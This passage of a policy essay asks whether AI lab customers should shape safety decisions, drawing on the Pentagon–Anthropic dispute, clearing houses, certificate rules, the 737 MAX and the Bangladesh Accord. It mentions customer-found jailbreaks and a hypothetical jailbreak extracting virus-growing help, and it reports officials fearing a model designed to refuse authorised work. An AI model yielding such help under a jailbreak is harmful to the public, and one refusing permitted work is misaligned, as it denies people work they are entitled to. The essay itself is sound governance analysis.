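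A retired chair of a listed company told Meyer of a more general objection, that directors need to speak candidly and find it hard to do so with a major customer in the room. The former chair did not object to customers coming to discuss a defined topic for a defined time. OpenAI moved in that direction when it replaced the observer seats with regular meetings for its partners and investors.

A panel that discussed only safeguards would avoid much of this trouble, because its members wouldn't hear about prices or strategy. But they might still learn when the next model is coming out, which a rival would want to know. Microsoft's early test in India also shows that a close partner has plans of its own.

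If a lab excluded rivals and investors, it would exclude Amazon, which is both and which found the jailbreak in Fable 5. Consultation also handles conflicts of interest better than voting does, because a lab can take Amazon's evidence seriously while allowing for its interests, but would have to count Amazon's vote in full whatever the reason behind it.

### Participation close to the application

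Even if customers deserve a say, they may gain little from having one in labs' biggest decisions. *Participation in the Age of Foundation Models* (Suresh, Tseng et al., 2024) reviewed how outsiders had helped shape general-purpose models. People had ranked pairs of answers, attacked models to find weaknesses, or voted on principles for a model to follow. In one such exercise, Anthropic asked a representative sample of 1,000 American adults to vote on principles and propose new ones.

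Suresh and colleagues sorted these efforts by how much power participants got, from consultation through inclusion and collaboration to ownership. Nearly all the efforts fell into the two weakest groups. The researchers call this limit the "participatory ceiling" and give two main reasons for it. Labs have little incentive to share control, and participation depends on knowledge of a particular setting, but a general model isn't built for one. A teacher could say a lot about a tutoring program in their own classroom, but not much about whether a model should prioritize being respectful or conveying clear intentions.

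One proposal is to add a shared layer for each field, between the general model and the finished product. In a hypothetical example from clinical care, patient groups pool recordings of different accents and dialects, decide which errors to test for, and use the recordings to improve a speech-to-text model. Each clinic then decides with its patients whether to use the resulting note-taking tool.

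Suresh and colleagues wrote about marginalised communities, which software companies are not, but their second reason also applies to companies. The hospital firm knows about clinical questions, not about whether a new model is safe to release. Hospitals and their suppliers could agree on a common list of exceptions and test questions and submit it to every lab, so that no lab would have to consult thousands of firms one at a time.

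General safeguards aren't completely fixed. Anthropic's August biology filter, for example, now contains exceptions for clinical work. Release is harder to handle field by field. A lab can use trusted access to open a model to one field first, but once the model is available to everyone, no arrangement among hospitals will affect how other people use it.

### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

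Large buyers already influence labs without a formal right. In 2025 the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention had the same problem as the hospital firm, because the ordinary commercial version of Claude refused some of its prompts. Anthropic promptly worked with its partners and the government to fix this. A small supplier could hardly expect the same attention. Supporters of formal rights can therefore argue that a proper procedure would expose the influence of big customers and give small ones a way to counter it.

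No customer has pressed a lab harder than the Pentagon pressed Anthropic. *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (US District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) gives the fullest account of the early months of the dispute. American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and in July 2025 the Pentagon awarded Anthropic an agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic had already relaxed its usage rules for the military, for example to allow offensive cyber operations. That autumn the Pentagon told the company to remove the remaining restrictions and accept a clause permitting "all lawful uses".

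Anthropic agreed to drop most of them but kept two, which ruled out lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. It argued that Claude wasn't reliable enough for autonomous warfare and that existing law wasn't written for the surveillance AI makes possible. Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing either limit and couldn't directly see how the Pentagon used the model.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and Emil Michael, an under secretary at the Pentagon, exchanged draft clauses for about three months. On 24 February 2026 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, told Amodei that other suppliers "would never hold any veto power over" the department, and set a deadline of 5 p.m. on 27 February. If Anthropic refused, Hegseth would label it a supply-chain risk, a designation meant for suppliers that might spy on or sabotage the government. He also raised the possibility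 of declaring the company essential to national security and forcing it to supply Claude without the limits.

Amodei publicly refused on 26 February. The next day, more than an hour before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth then announced the designation and barred defence contractors from doing any business with the company, including non-military work. No American company had received the designation before, according to Chatham House. On 5 June a national security directive applied the same idea to the whole industry by requiring agencies to end contracts with AI companies that limit how the government uses their technology.

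#### Two courts, two answers

Anthropic challenged the designation in two courts because the Pentagon had relied on two laws. On 27 August the California court held that the government had illegally punished the company for its public criticism and had denied it a proper chance to respond first. Officials had made their whole case in a four-page memorandum and later backed away from its main argument, that Anthropic could access Claude after delivery. The court also noted that the Pentagon kept negotiating after the ban, telling Anthropic "we are very close here".

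The appeals court in Washington considered the other law, which the government has rarely used, as the regulation blog Notice & Comment pointed out. On 25 September it ruled two to one for the Pentagon. The majority said officials "reasonably feared" Anthropic might design Claude to refuse work they considered authorised and necessary (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). The court found "ample support" for the label (Stanciuc, 2026, *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*). The Pentagon can therefore keep removing Claude from its systems and excluding it from defence work.

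That ruling may not be the last. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and the request was still pending in mid-November. Anthropic argues that the decision leaves American companies open to punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, thinks the full court will probably rehear the case, because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

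#### What a formal right would have changed

The buyer's case also deserves consideration. Writing for the America First Policy Institute in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, Thayer (2026) accepts that a company may criticise the government and refuse its business, but objects to a supplier of mission-critical AI keeping control over lawful military uses. This is close to Wang's position that whoever takes an action should have the final say over it.

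If a company's AI agent sends a file to the wrong law firm, the company suffers much of the harm, but if the Pentagon's model picks the wrong target or collects data on millions of Americans, most of the harm falls on people outside the Pentagon. Wang argues that deployers should have authority because they bear the consequences, so the argument is much weaker for the Pentagon. The government can answer that it represents the American public, which no ordinary customer can claim, but the people most at risk from autonomous weapons are mostly foreigners who can't vote in American elections.

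A formal right for customers to be heard would probably have changed very little. It would have exposed little, since both sides had already put their reasons in writing and aired them in public. Publicity may even have made things worse, because officials cited Anthropic's "increasingly hostile manner through the press" as a reason not to trust it. A customer panel also couldn't have balanced the Pentagon's power, which came from being part of the government. The California court accepted that the department, like any buyer, was free to choose another supplier, but it held that the department's punishment of Anthropic, which no private customer could have imposed, was illegal.

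The argument works better for ordinary large buyers. Anthropic advertised that the biggest banks helped rewrite its data rule, so outsiders know about that, but they don't know what else those banks asked for or which requests the company turned down. A lab could publish the safeguard changes that large customers have requested, along with its answers, which would expose their influence without adding to it. Giving every customer an equal vote would help the hospital firm a little, but the bank would also have a vote, and its chief executive could still call the lab's chief executive.

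## Customers' influence on safety in other industries

The big banks that lobby AI labs informally have a formal role at clearing houses, another of their suppliers, where European law gives them seats on the committees that advise on risk. Website owners, airlines and clothing brands have also influenced their suppliers' safety decisions, in very different ways. For all four industries there is some record of what customers could do, and in a few cases of what happened afterwards.

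### Clearing houses

A clearing house guarantees financial contracts. If a factory has agreed to buy next winter's electricity at a fixed price and the seller goes bankrupt, the clearing house must honor the deal. Only approved firms, mostly large banks, can deal with it directly. These firms are called clearing members, and everyone else trades as a client of one. Each member deposits collateral against its own trades and also pays into a shared default fund.

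The default fund gives members a reason to care about safety that AI customers mostly lack. Suppose a member collapses owing $100 million, and its own deposits and the clearing house's capital cover $70 million. The surviving members' contributions pay the other $30 million, so a bank that supplied a tenth of those contributions loses $3 million on trades it had nothing to do with. But safety also costs members money every day, because they can't use the collateral they post for anything else. Each member would presumably like strict rules for the others and looser ones for itself.

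Under Article 28 of the European Market Infrastructure Regulation (EMIR), every clearing house must have a risk committee made up of clearing members, clients and independent directors. No group may have a majority. The current text, in ESMA's *Article 28 Risk committee*, also requires an independent director to chair the committee, which reports straight to the board. (ESMA is the EU's securities regulator.)

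The committee advises on anything that may affect how the clearing house manages risk, such as a significant change to its risk model, the criteria for admitting members or a plan to clear a new kind of contract. The clearing house doesn't need this advice for its daily operations, and in an emergency it only has to make reasonable efforts to consult. If the chair decides that a committee member has a conflict of interest on a matter, that person can't vote on it.

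The board can reject the advice, but it must then promptly tell the committee, the national regulator and ESMA, and explain why. Any single committee member may also tell the national regulator that the board has not followed the advice. Under this unusual form of comply-or-explain, the public may never read the board's reasons, because committee members must keep what they hear confidential, but a regulator with the power to act on them does.

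#### Who gets the seats

The law gives clearing houses a lot of freedom in dividing up the committee's seats. At the London Metal Exchange's clearing house, which follows the UK's version of EMIR, the committee has between six and 14 people. LME's *Executive and board committees* allows up to seven clearing members, four clients and three independent directors. At full size, the clearing members have half the votes, so they can't outvote the other two groups combined, and the clients need support from at least one other group to win a vote.

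At the clearing house ECC, the management board invites members and clients to join the risk committee "in its free discretion", according to ECC's *Risk Committee Terms of Reference* (2025). Its criteria include their share of the collateral, their trading volume and the number of clients they serve. Other criteria, such as country and range of products, may add some variety, but a small trader is unlikely to be invited. It is also slightly awkward that managers choose the people whose advice is supposed to be independent of management.

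The United States adopted a similar rule more recently. In June 2023 the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, the US derivatives regulator, voted unanimously to make clearing houses consult committees of members and customers on matters that could materially affect a clearing house's risk profile (CFTC, 2023). The final rule, CFTC's *Governance Requirements for Derivatives Clearing Organizations*, also sets minimum requirements for rotating committee members and makes clearing houses set fitness standards for them. Clearing houses had until July 2024 to comply, according to findknowdo's *CFTC Rule Establishing New Governance Requirements for DCOs Becomes Effective*.

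Rotation should make it harder for the same few banks to keep the seats indefinitely. FIA's *CFTC approves updated DCO governance rules* reports that the Commission's chair, Rostin Behnam, also pointed to separate working groups in which every member and customer could raise concerns about risk. The hospital firm would benefit more from such a group than from being eligible for a seat it had no chance of winning.

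Outsiders can't easily tell how much these committees have influenced decisions. If a clearing house demands more collateral on its committee's advice, the announcement looks the same as if management had thought of it alone. EU regulators can see more because they receive an explanation whenever a board rejects advice. But even a complete set of these explanations wouldn't include the bad ideas that managers dropped because they expected the committee to object.

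The chain of companies closely resembles the one in AI, with clearing members corresponding to cloud hosts and their clients to the hospital firm. But when a clearing house accepts a reckless member, the other members may have to pay for the resulting losses, whereas AI customers bear little of the harm from misuse. Clearing members' seats are therefore better evidence for giving customers a say over reliability than over misuse.

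### Web certificates

When someone visits their bank's website, the browser checks the site's certificate, a file in which an outside company, called the issuer, vouches that the site is genuine. The website owner is the issuer's customer. Browser makers decide which issuers' certificates their software accepts.

The companies that issue website security certificates agree on common rules with browser makers in the CA/Browser Forum, a voluntary body. A proposal passes only if it wins two-thirds of the issuers' votes and a majority of the browser makers' votes. Website owners have no vote, so they depend on the issuers to represent them, while ordinary people, who may lose their savings to a fake bank site, depend on the browser makers.

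#### The 2019 vote

In 2019, a website's security certificate could last up to 825 days. Somebody who sold a web address may still have held a working certificate for it, and could have used it to impersonate the new owner. An issuer could also reuse an identity check for up to 825 days and then issue a certificate for another 825, so one mistake might cause trouble for four and a half years. For these reasons, Ryan Sleevi of Google proposed in CA/Browser Forum's *Ballot SC022v2* (2019) that both limits be cut to about a year.

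All seven browser makers that voted supported the proposal. The issuers voted 20 to 11 against, with two abstentions, so it got 35% of their votes when it needed two-thirds. That was still far more support than an earlier attempt had received. Helme recalls in *Ballot SC22* that only one issuer, Let's Encrypt, backed that attempt, and that the browser makers were divided on it.

Some of the opponents said that they were listening to their customers. Explaining the no vote of the issuer Entrust Datacard, Bailey (2019), in *Ballot SC22*, cited surveys by three companies:

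| Company | Customers who replied | Opposed to the change |
|---|---|---|
| DigiCert | 545 | 81% |
| Entrust Datacard | 573 | 83% |
| GoDaddy | 2,732 | 82% |

Both small and large customers disliked the idea of a shorter limit. Most of GoDaddy's customers were small businesses, while half of Entrust's respondents had more than 7,000 employees. They probably disliked it because most of them replaced their certificates by hand. At Entrust, 75% used no automation, and some customers said it was impossible in their systems. A shorter limit meant doing a tedious job twice as often, and a website would break if somebody forgot.

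These surveys are good evidence of what the change would cost website owners. They are much weaker evidence about whether it was worth the cost, because website owners, like AI customers, rarely see the harm that a safeguard prevents. The people who replied had also chosen to, and the companies asking had their own views. (DigiCert doesn't appear on either side in the published vote.)

Bailey reasonably complained that the proposal's supporters had not provided a comprehensive security analysis. Bailey wanted a special committee of browser makers, certificate issuers, website owners and others to decide when to shorten certificate lifetimes. That would have given customers a direct part in the discussion, and browser makers would have had to defend their case to the people who would do the work.

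#### Apple's decision

Apple ended the argument a few months later by announcing that it would impose a 398-day limit on its own. Its representative, Clint Wilson, told a meeting in Bratislava in February 2020 that Apple felt the need to protect its users, according to CA/Browser Forum's *Minutes of the F2F 49 Meeting in Bratislava, Slovakia, 19-20 February 2020* (2020). The limit applied to certificates issued from 1 September, so website owners had about six months' notice and could keep their existing certificates.

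No issuer could sensibly keep selling certificates that iPhones would reject. Chrome and Mozilla followed Apple, and the Forum then adopted the limit too. Sectigo's *Root Causes 486* describes these events from an issuer's perspective.

In April 2025 the Forum approved a much stricter limit. From March 2029, certificates will last at most 47 days, and issuers will have to recheck every ten days who controls a web address. The issuers voted 25 to none in favour, with five abstentions, according to CA/Browser Forum's *Ballot SC081v3* (2025). At least six of those that voted no in 2019 voted yes, including GoDaddy, and Entrust abstained. The first step is already in force. Since March 2026, the issuer SSL.com has sold certificates lasting no more than 198 days, according to an update on its page *398-Day Browser Limit for SSL/TLS Certificates Begins September 1, 2020*.

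The vote count fits two explanations. The issuers may have changed their minds, since the new proposal came with a longer argument and nearly four years to adapt, and automation had become easier. They may also have seen little point in voting no, having learned in 2020 that the browser makers could impose a limit without them.

Shorter-lived certificates seem to be safer, although the best available figure comes from a simulation. In *Stale TLS Certificates*, Ma, Faulkenberry and colleagues (2023) looked for cases in which an outsider still held a valid certificate for a web address they didn't control. They estimated that a 90-day limit would reduce this kind of access by 75% compared with a 398-day limit. They also give wider ranges, such as a 42–70% fall in the number of outdated certificates, which they call optimistic. They did not measure the effect of Apple's own limit. They also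 couldn't tell how often attackers used outdated certificates, though known criminals or other malicious actors held some of them.

On the scale of voice set out earlier, the issuers had close to a full veto within the Forum, because a little over a third of them could block a stricter rule. They used it to spare their customers a real inconvenience, which left people outside the Forum worse off. Apple could get around them because it controlled which certificates its own browser accepted. It could refuse long-lived certificates but couldn't make Google accept them, so its power mostly favored caution.

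A cloud host has a weaker version of this power over a lab. Microsoft could delay Grok 4 on its own platform and add a filter, but anyone who disliked that could get the model from xAI. An AI lab can tighten a safeguard without its customers' votes, which puts it in a stronger position than the browser makers were in at the Forum. Giving customers a blocking vote would create the same problem that the browser makers had to work around.

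### The Boeing 737 MAX

Southwest Airlines influenced Boeing through a December 2011 contract, in which Boeing agreed to pay Southwest $1 million for every 737 MAX it delivered if Southwest's pilots couldn't switch freely between the MAX and the previous model, the 737 NG. Boeing also agreed to cover Southwest's training costs beyond ten hours if the US aviation regulator, the FAA, required more than ten hours or any simulator time. The terms appear in *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), which the Democratic staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure wrote after an 18-month investigation.

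Southwest had practical reasons to want this. As late as January 2020, there were only 34 full-motion MAX simulators in the world. Southwest had three of them for nearly 10,000 pilots. If every pilot had needed a simulator session, the airline might have waited months to use planes it had already bought.

The committee's staff calculated that a simulator requirement would have cost Boeing nearly $400 million under the contract. They seem to have counted the 34 planes Southwest already had, the 246 on firm order and the 115 it only had an option to buy. Boeing would therefore have owed the full amount only if Southwest had taken every plane.

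#### What Boeing left out

Boeing made avoiding simulator training a design objective for the MAX. In 2013 an engineer suggested adding a synthetic airspeed indicator, which is a computer-based check on the plane's speed readings. Boeing's 787 already had one. Managers rejected the idea because of the cost and because it might have led to a simulator training requirement.

The same objective affected how Boeing presented MCAS, software that could push the plane's nose down without a command from the pilot. According to minutes of a June 2013 meeting, calling MCAS a new function might mean "a greater certification and training impact", so staff planned to describe it as an addition to an existing system. Boeing later got the FAA's permission to remove MCAS from the pilots' manual.

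Boeing had a warning that pilots might struggle with MCAS. In 2012 one of its test pilots took more than ten seconds to respond when the system activated in a simulator, and found the result "catastrophic". The FAA still approved computer-based training that pilots could finish in about two hours. MCAS then activated wrongly on a Lion Air flight in October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019. Both planes crashed, killing all 346 people on board. In January 2020 Boeing recommended simulator training for every MAX pilot.

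#### How much was Southwest's doing

Southwest's contract and the MAX's design objective probably had a common cause. Airlines wanted a new plane without a large training bill, and Boeing wanted to sell it to them. The contract alone is too simple an explanation for the design, since the two most senior managers of the MAX programme told the committee's staff that they had taken no part in negotiating it and were largely unaware of it. Boeing was also promising airlines in general that their pilots wouldn't need simulator training.

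Airlines also differed in what they wanted, and Boeing put pressure on one that wanted to be more careful. Shortly after the FAA certified the 737 MAX, the airline was considering simulator training for its pilots, and Boeing's chief technical pilot for the 737 talked it out of the idea. He later boasted that such efforts had saved Boeing "a sick amount of $$$$".

That airline could have resisted more easily if it had known more. Boeing also didn't tell airlines that a cockpit alert didn't work on most MAX planes. The alert should have warned pilots when two sensors disagreed, but Boeing had mistakenly linked it to an optional extra. Employees knew about this in 2017, and some started the process of telling customers, but the message never went out. Neither Boeing nor the FAA considers the alert critical to safety. Still, Lion Air's crews didn't know that theirs wasn't working, and a simple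 right to information would have required Boeing to tell the airline.

#### A penalty clause for a filter

An AI customer could ask for terms similar to Southwest's. Suppose a lab promises each of 50 large customers a $2 million credit if a change to its filters pushes the share of requests wrongly blocked above an agreed rate. Tightening the filters past that rate would then cost the lab $100 million, even if it had a good reason. The clause would shift the cost of wrong blocks to the lab and affect the safeguards that protect everyone else, without giving any customer a vote. Contracts are also private, and the public learned Southwest's terms from a congressional investigation after two crashes.

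The comparison has limits. A crash would have harmed Southwest's own passengers and crews, so the airline had far more to lose from a dangerous MAX than a hospital supplier has from a stranger's misuse of an AI model. Aircraft also need a regulator's approval before they can carry passengers, although this gave limited protection with the MAX. In 2015, FAA staff listed six systems on the MAX, not including MCAS, that might call for more training than Boeing wanted, and the agency still approved the plane without requiring simulator training.

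### The Bangladesh Accord

Clothing brands have used their power as customers to push for safer factories. In April 2013, the Rana Plaza building in Bangladesh, which housed garment factories, collapsed, killing at least 1,134 people and injuring over 2,000, according to Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Bangladesh* (2020). The next month, brands and trade unions representing the workers set up the Accord on Fire and Building Safety in Bangladesh, which they controlled jointly.

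The Accord's inspectors checked factories for dangers such as weak structures and bad wiring, and published what they found. A factory then had to carry out a list of repairs. If it made no progress, the Accord could force the brands to stop buying from it, as The Daily Star explains. This was a serious threat because a factory might sell to several of the brands. The rule also took the decision away from any one brand's purchasing department, which might otherwise have kept using an unsafe factory because it was cheap.

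The factories repaired most of what the inspectors found. According to an early progress report, summarised by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, they had fixed 81% of the problems from the first inspections, and 107 factories had completed all their repairs. By 1 January 2020 they had completed 91% of the work and 273 factories had finished, according to Just Style, a trade publication. The figure had been 89% a year earlier, so progress had slowed, perhaps because the last repairs were the most expensive.

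These are impressive figures for a programme covering well over a thousand factories, but they don't measure how many repairs the Accord caused. Some owners would have strengthened their buildings anyway after Rana Plaza collapsed. The 81% also included repairs that factories had reported but inspectors had not yet verified. And the repair rate doesn't directly measure how many lives the repairs saved.

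#### The handover in 2020

In June 2020 the Accord handed its work in Bangladesh to a new body, the Ready-Made Garment (RMG) Sustainability Council. Factory owners now shared control with the brands and unions, the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre reported at the time. The council inherited the Accord's staff and operations, according to the International Accord's *RSC*. It also kept full public disclosure of inspection results, which the parties had agreed in January, according to Fair Wear's *Update on RMG Sustainability Council RSC in Bangladesh* (2020).

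But the council lost the Accord's main enforcement power, because it can't legally force brands to stop buying from a factory that is behind on its repairs. Labour groups worried from the start that the arrangement was voluntary. In December 2020, 78% of the factories the council covered had completed at least 90% of their repairs, while more than 1,000 were behind schedule (RSC, 2020).

The delays may have had causes other than the loss of that power. The council inherited many unfinished repairs, and its first six months fell in the middle of the Covid-19 pandemic. Its early record is therefore a poor test of whether a binding agreement works better than a voluntary one.

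#### How AI differs from garments

The nearest equivalent in AI would be a group of large deployers jointly promising to stop buying from any lab that failed an independent safety inspection, instead of each quietly switching supplier. This would be much harder to carry out, because a clothing brand could choose from a great many factories, while a bank that wants a top model has perhaps three or four suppliers. An inspector can also measure the strength of a concrete column more easily than the risk that a model will help somebody build a weapon.

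The other difficulty is finding someone to fill the unions' role. Garment workers knew which building they worked in and had organisations to speak for them. People who will be harmed by a future cyberattack don't know it yet, so a lab or a regulator would have to choose someone to represent them. Brands also had a reputation to protect, because their labels could be found in the rubble of a collapsed factory. A deployer has less reason to join if news reports about an attack never name it.

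### Comparing the four cases

The cases differ in who is harmed when safety fails, whether those people have seats in the group, whether the group's decisions are binding, and whether anyone can overrule them.

| Case | Who bears the harm | Do they have seats? | Are decisions binding? | Who can overrule them? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clearing houses | Members and clients, then the wider economy | Members and clients do | No, the committee advises | The board, if it explains itself to regulators |
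| Web certificates | Website visitors and owners | No | Yes, as a Forum rule | A large browser maker, by being stricter |
| Boeing 737 MAX | Passengers and crews, and airlines to some extent | No | Yes, Boeing had to pay if it missed the target | The FAA, by requiring more training |
| Bangladesh Accord | Factory workers | Yes, through unions | Yes, until 2020 | No single brand or factory |

AI customers who dislike a filter against misuse are most like the website owners, because misuse mostly endangers other people. A hospital worried about wrong doses is closer to a clearing member, since it would pay for some of the damage.

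Seats for the people at risk seem valuable. Workers' unions had seats under the Bangladesh Accord, where customers helped to get buildings repaired, while nobody represented passengers when Boeing and Southwest signed their contract. But the Accord began a month after more than a thousand people had died, when brands were under enormous pressure to act. Union seats might have achieved much less without a recent disaster.

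A binding right seems to make customers more powerful without making them more careful. Boeing's promise to pay and the Accord's power to cut off a factory were both enforceable, but Boeing's promise discouraged a safety measure, while the Accord's power forced factory owners to carry out safety measures. The clearing-house committees have less power, so they could also do less damage if their members wanted the wrong thing.

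It also matters who can overrule the group and whether they have a reason to. Apple could insist on shorter-lived certificates and had reason to, because its users were at risk. The FAA could have required simulator training but didn't. An AI lab can usually overrule its customers, but whether that protects people who aren't customers depends on the lab's incentives.

Four hand-picked cases can't establish a general rule. They are well documented partly because something dramatic happened in most of them, and they differ in many ways that the table leaves out. But customers don't always want less safety, since clothing brands joined a safety scheme that burdened their own suppliers.

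## How a limited right would work in practice

Customers have pushed for more safety in some industries and less in others, so a lab can't assume that its customers will be correct or that they will be mistaken. A sensible limited right would make it easy for customers to correct the lab's mistakes and hard for them to weaken its safeguards. The four designs in this section are meant to do both. Their deadlines and numbers are invented, as are the two decisions used to test them.

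### Four designs

Under *notice and appeal*, the lab tells every customer 30 days before it tightens a filter, narrows its usage rules or retires a model. In an emergency it can act at once, but a named executive must sign a statement of the reason, the lab must tell customers within an hour, and the change expires after 14 days unless the executive signs again. A customer who thinks a filter wrongly blocked something can appeal to someone at the lab who didn't set the filter. The lab must answer within five working days, or within one day if a patient's treatment depends on it.

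Under a *duty to answer*, a lab must reply in writing within five days when a customer reports misuse or a jailbreak, explaining what it will do and why. Anthropic has proposed a comparable deadline for labs' own reports to government. Its framework would give labs 15 days to report serious security incidents, according to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*.

An advisory council would have 12 members: three large customers, three small ones, two independent experts and four people who speak for third parties, such as a public-health doctor and an engineer from a water utility. Customers would hold half the seats, so they couldn't outvote everyone else. The lab would have to follow the council's recommendations or explain to the council why it hadn't.

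A *one-way veto* belongs to five large deployers. Any one of them can stop a release, or a loosening of safeguards, for 30 days.

### A release planned in three weeks

On 1 March a lab decides to release a new model on 22 March. The new model has a looser biology filter, so it will answer more clinical questions. It also has a stricter cybersecurity filter, which will block some ordinary debugging requests.

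| Design | Who learns what, and when | What they can change |
|---|---|---|
| Notice and appeal | All customers hear about both filters on 1 March and get a test version | Particular wrong blocks, on appeal |
| Duty to answer | A customer who reports a flaw gets a written reply within five days | Nothing directly |
| Advisory council | Members get a draft risk summary on 1 March, advise by 11 March and get a reply by 16 March | Anything, if they persuade the lab |
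| One-way veto | Five deployers get the summary on 1 March and can object until 15 March | The launch date, or the looser biology filter |

The lab can give thirty days' notice and still launch in three weeks, because the hospital firm can carry on with the old model. The lab can launch on 22 March as long as it doesn't move existing customers to the new model before 31 March. Meanwhile, the firm can run 500 typical questions through the test version and appeal against any wrong blocks before doctors encounter them.

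The duty to answer doesn't guarantee a reply before launch. If a bank with early access reports a jailbreak on 10 March, the executives will have the finding and their own staff's reply before they approve the launch. If the bank reports it on 20 March, the reply isn't due until three days after the launch. The lab should therefore have to answer every report about an unreleased model before releasing it. A short answer would be enough, so a rival couldn't delay the launch by submitting a weak report the night before.

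The council would probably split over biology. The small customers would welcome the looser filter and the public-health doctor would oppose it, though they might still agree that verified hospitals should get it first. The veto holders have more power than the council, but they can only block a change or let it through. They can stop the biology change but can't do anything about the cybersecurity filter, which is more likely to annoy their own programmers. The hospital firm may learn of a veto only when 22 March passes without a new model.

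### A safeguard failure found overnight

At 2 a.m. on a Tuesday, the lab's staff confirm that a new jailbreak gets the released model to give detailed help with growing a dangerous virus. A precise fix will take until Saturday, so at 3 a.m. the executive on duty switches on a crude filter that sends every microbiology question to an older, weaker model.

| Design | Who learns what, and when | What they can change |
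|---|---|---|
| Notice and appeal | All customers hear by 4 a.m. that the older model now answers microbiology questions | Particular wrong blocks, within a day if urgent |
| Duty to answer | The customer who found the jailbreak, if one did, gets a reply | Nothing directly |
| Advisory council | Members get a report that morning | How long the crude filter stays and whom it covers, if they persuade the lab |
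| One-way veto | Five deployers get the same report that morning | Nothing until the lab wants to loosen the filter |

The notice has to be machine-readable because nobody at the hospital firm is awake at 4 a.m. The firm's software can then warn doctors when they start work. By noon the firm can appeal for an exception for antibiotic doses. The protection has a 14-day limit, but the executive can renew it with a signature, so it doesn't lapse by accident. Each renewal leaves a record of who wanted it.

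Five days is far too long for a customer who found the jailbreak to wait for a reply. The deadline could depend on a severity scale like the one Anthropic drafted in July, with an hour for a critical jailbreak and five days for a trivial one. The lab might reply only that it has blocked the technique.

A council can't usefully meet at 3 a.m., so its right needs the same emergency exception that EU law gives clearing houses. Over the following week, the council could review whether hospitals need the crude filter and whether the lab is too quick to declare emergencies.

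The veto becomes a problem on Saturday, when the precise fix is ready. Replacing the crude filter counts as loosening a safeguard, so any of the five deployers can block it for 30 days. A payroll company with a veto loses nothing if doctors get worse answers for another month, and it may sincerely prefer to be careful. The temporary filter could therefore stay in place much longer than the lab intended. The rules would have to let the lab undo its own emergency measures without the deployers' approval, at least once an outsider had checked the fix.

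### Testing whether the authority is real

A right can look good in a charter and do nothing. In October 2026, Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues (2026), in *Who Can Say No?*, proposed four requirements for any lab that claims somebody can stop a dangerous decision:

- a named person who owns the decision, not just a committee or a job title
- the date on which the arrangement took effect, or will
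- a number that somebody else can measure
- a stop that somebody has used, or tested under independent observation, or an honest statement that neither has happened.

If an answer lacks any of these, they would publish it as a non-answer. Three of the four authors work on tools for reviewing decisions, so they stand to benefit if labs keep more records. But anyone can apply the tests without those tools.

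Labs' own safety frameworks have done badly on similar questions. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored 12 companies against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18%, and the highest was Anthropic's 34%. The researchers often couldn't tell who had the final decision or a veto, and phrases like "may consider" left pauses to the company's discretion. Anthropic's current policy is clearer because it gives the decision to the holders of two posts.

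All four designs could have a start date. They differ on the other requirements.

| Design | Named person | Number | Stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notice and appeal | The executive who signs an emergency exception | Share of appeals that succeed | None |
| Duty to answer | Whoever signs the reply | Reports that led to a fix | None |
| Advisory council | The executive who rejects advice | Decisions that changed after advice | None |
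| One-way veto | The person at each deployer who can object | Vetoes, and how many an outsider later found justified | Yes, if it works |

Three of the designs make the lab answer to its customers without giving them the power to stop a decision. That is acceptable if someone else has that power, and customers' bias towards looser filters is a reason to prefer someone else. Rosenbacke and colleagues think the most informative number is how many decisions changed after a challenge, before anyone needed to stop them, and they don't treat a high number of stops as a good score. A council could publish the number of changed decisions every year. If it were still zero after 20 pieces of advice, small customers would know that taking part wasn't worth their time.

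The last test is the most worrying one for a veto. Microsoft tested an early GPT-4 in India without waiting for the joint safety board, and Swiss regulators had broad powers over Credit Suisse but never used the strongest of them before the bank collapsed in 2023. In an inexpensive drill, an observer could ask a deployer, without warning, to stop a mock release on a Sunday, then time how long the lab's engineers took to act. The drill could also reveal whether the emergency contact had left the company.

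Rosenbacke and colleagues also suggest an order for introducing such rules. A lab can first publish its arrangements without anyone's agreement. A contract then makes them binding on those who sign, and a law extends them to companies that wouldn't sign. A lab could publish its arrangements for notice and appeal almost immediately. The binding version should go into the lab's standard terms, because a small supplier is unlikely to be able to negotiate its own clause.

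### Practical objections

#### Delay

Requiring advance notice would be less of a problem for release schedules than for small updates. Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, observed that labs were changing their models almost every week. If each change needed 30 days' notice, every fix would be delayed by a month, and customers would soon stop reading the notices.

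The rule therefore needs a threshold. The lab could publish a set of harmless test questions and give notice only when a change would raise the share it blocks by more than one percentage point. A lab could avoid giving notice by splitting a three-point change into six half-point ones, so the threshold should apply to the sum of all changes in the past 90 days.

#### Leaks

A notice doesn't have to describe an attack. The hospital firm needs to know that questions about growing bacteria will go to the older model, but not which trick made this necessary.

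A council needs more than that to give useful advice, and some of what it needs would help attackers or competitors. Labs already face this problem with evaluators. In November, METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), on how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, but METR could still publish its main conclusions and explain which kinds of evidence were missing.

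The council could work in much the same way, with its members getting the full reasons and everyone else a shorter version. Rosenbacke and colleagues would let a lab keep the content of a decision record secret, but never the fact that the record exists. They would also require the lab to give a reason and a time limit for whatever it withholds. Readers would still have to trust the people who saw the full version, and there doesn't seem to be a way around that.

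#### Competition law

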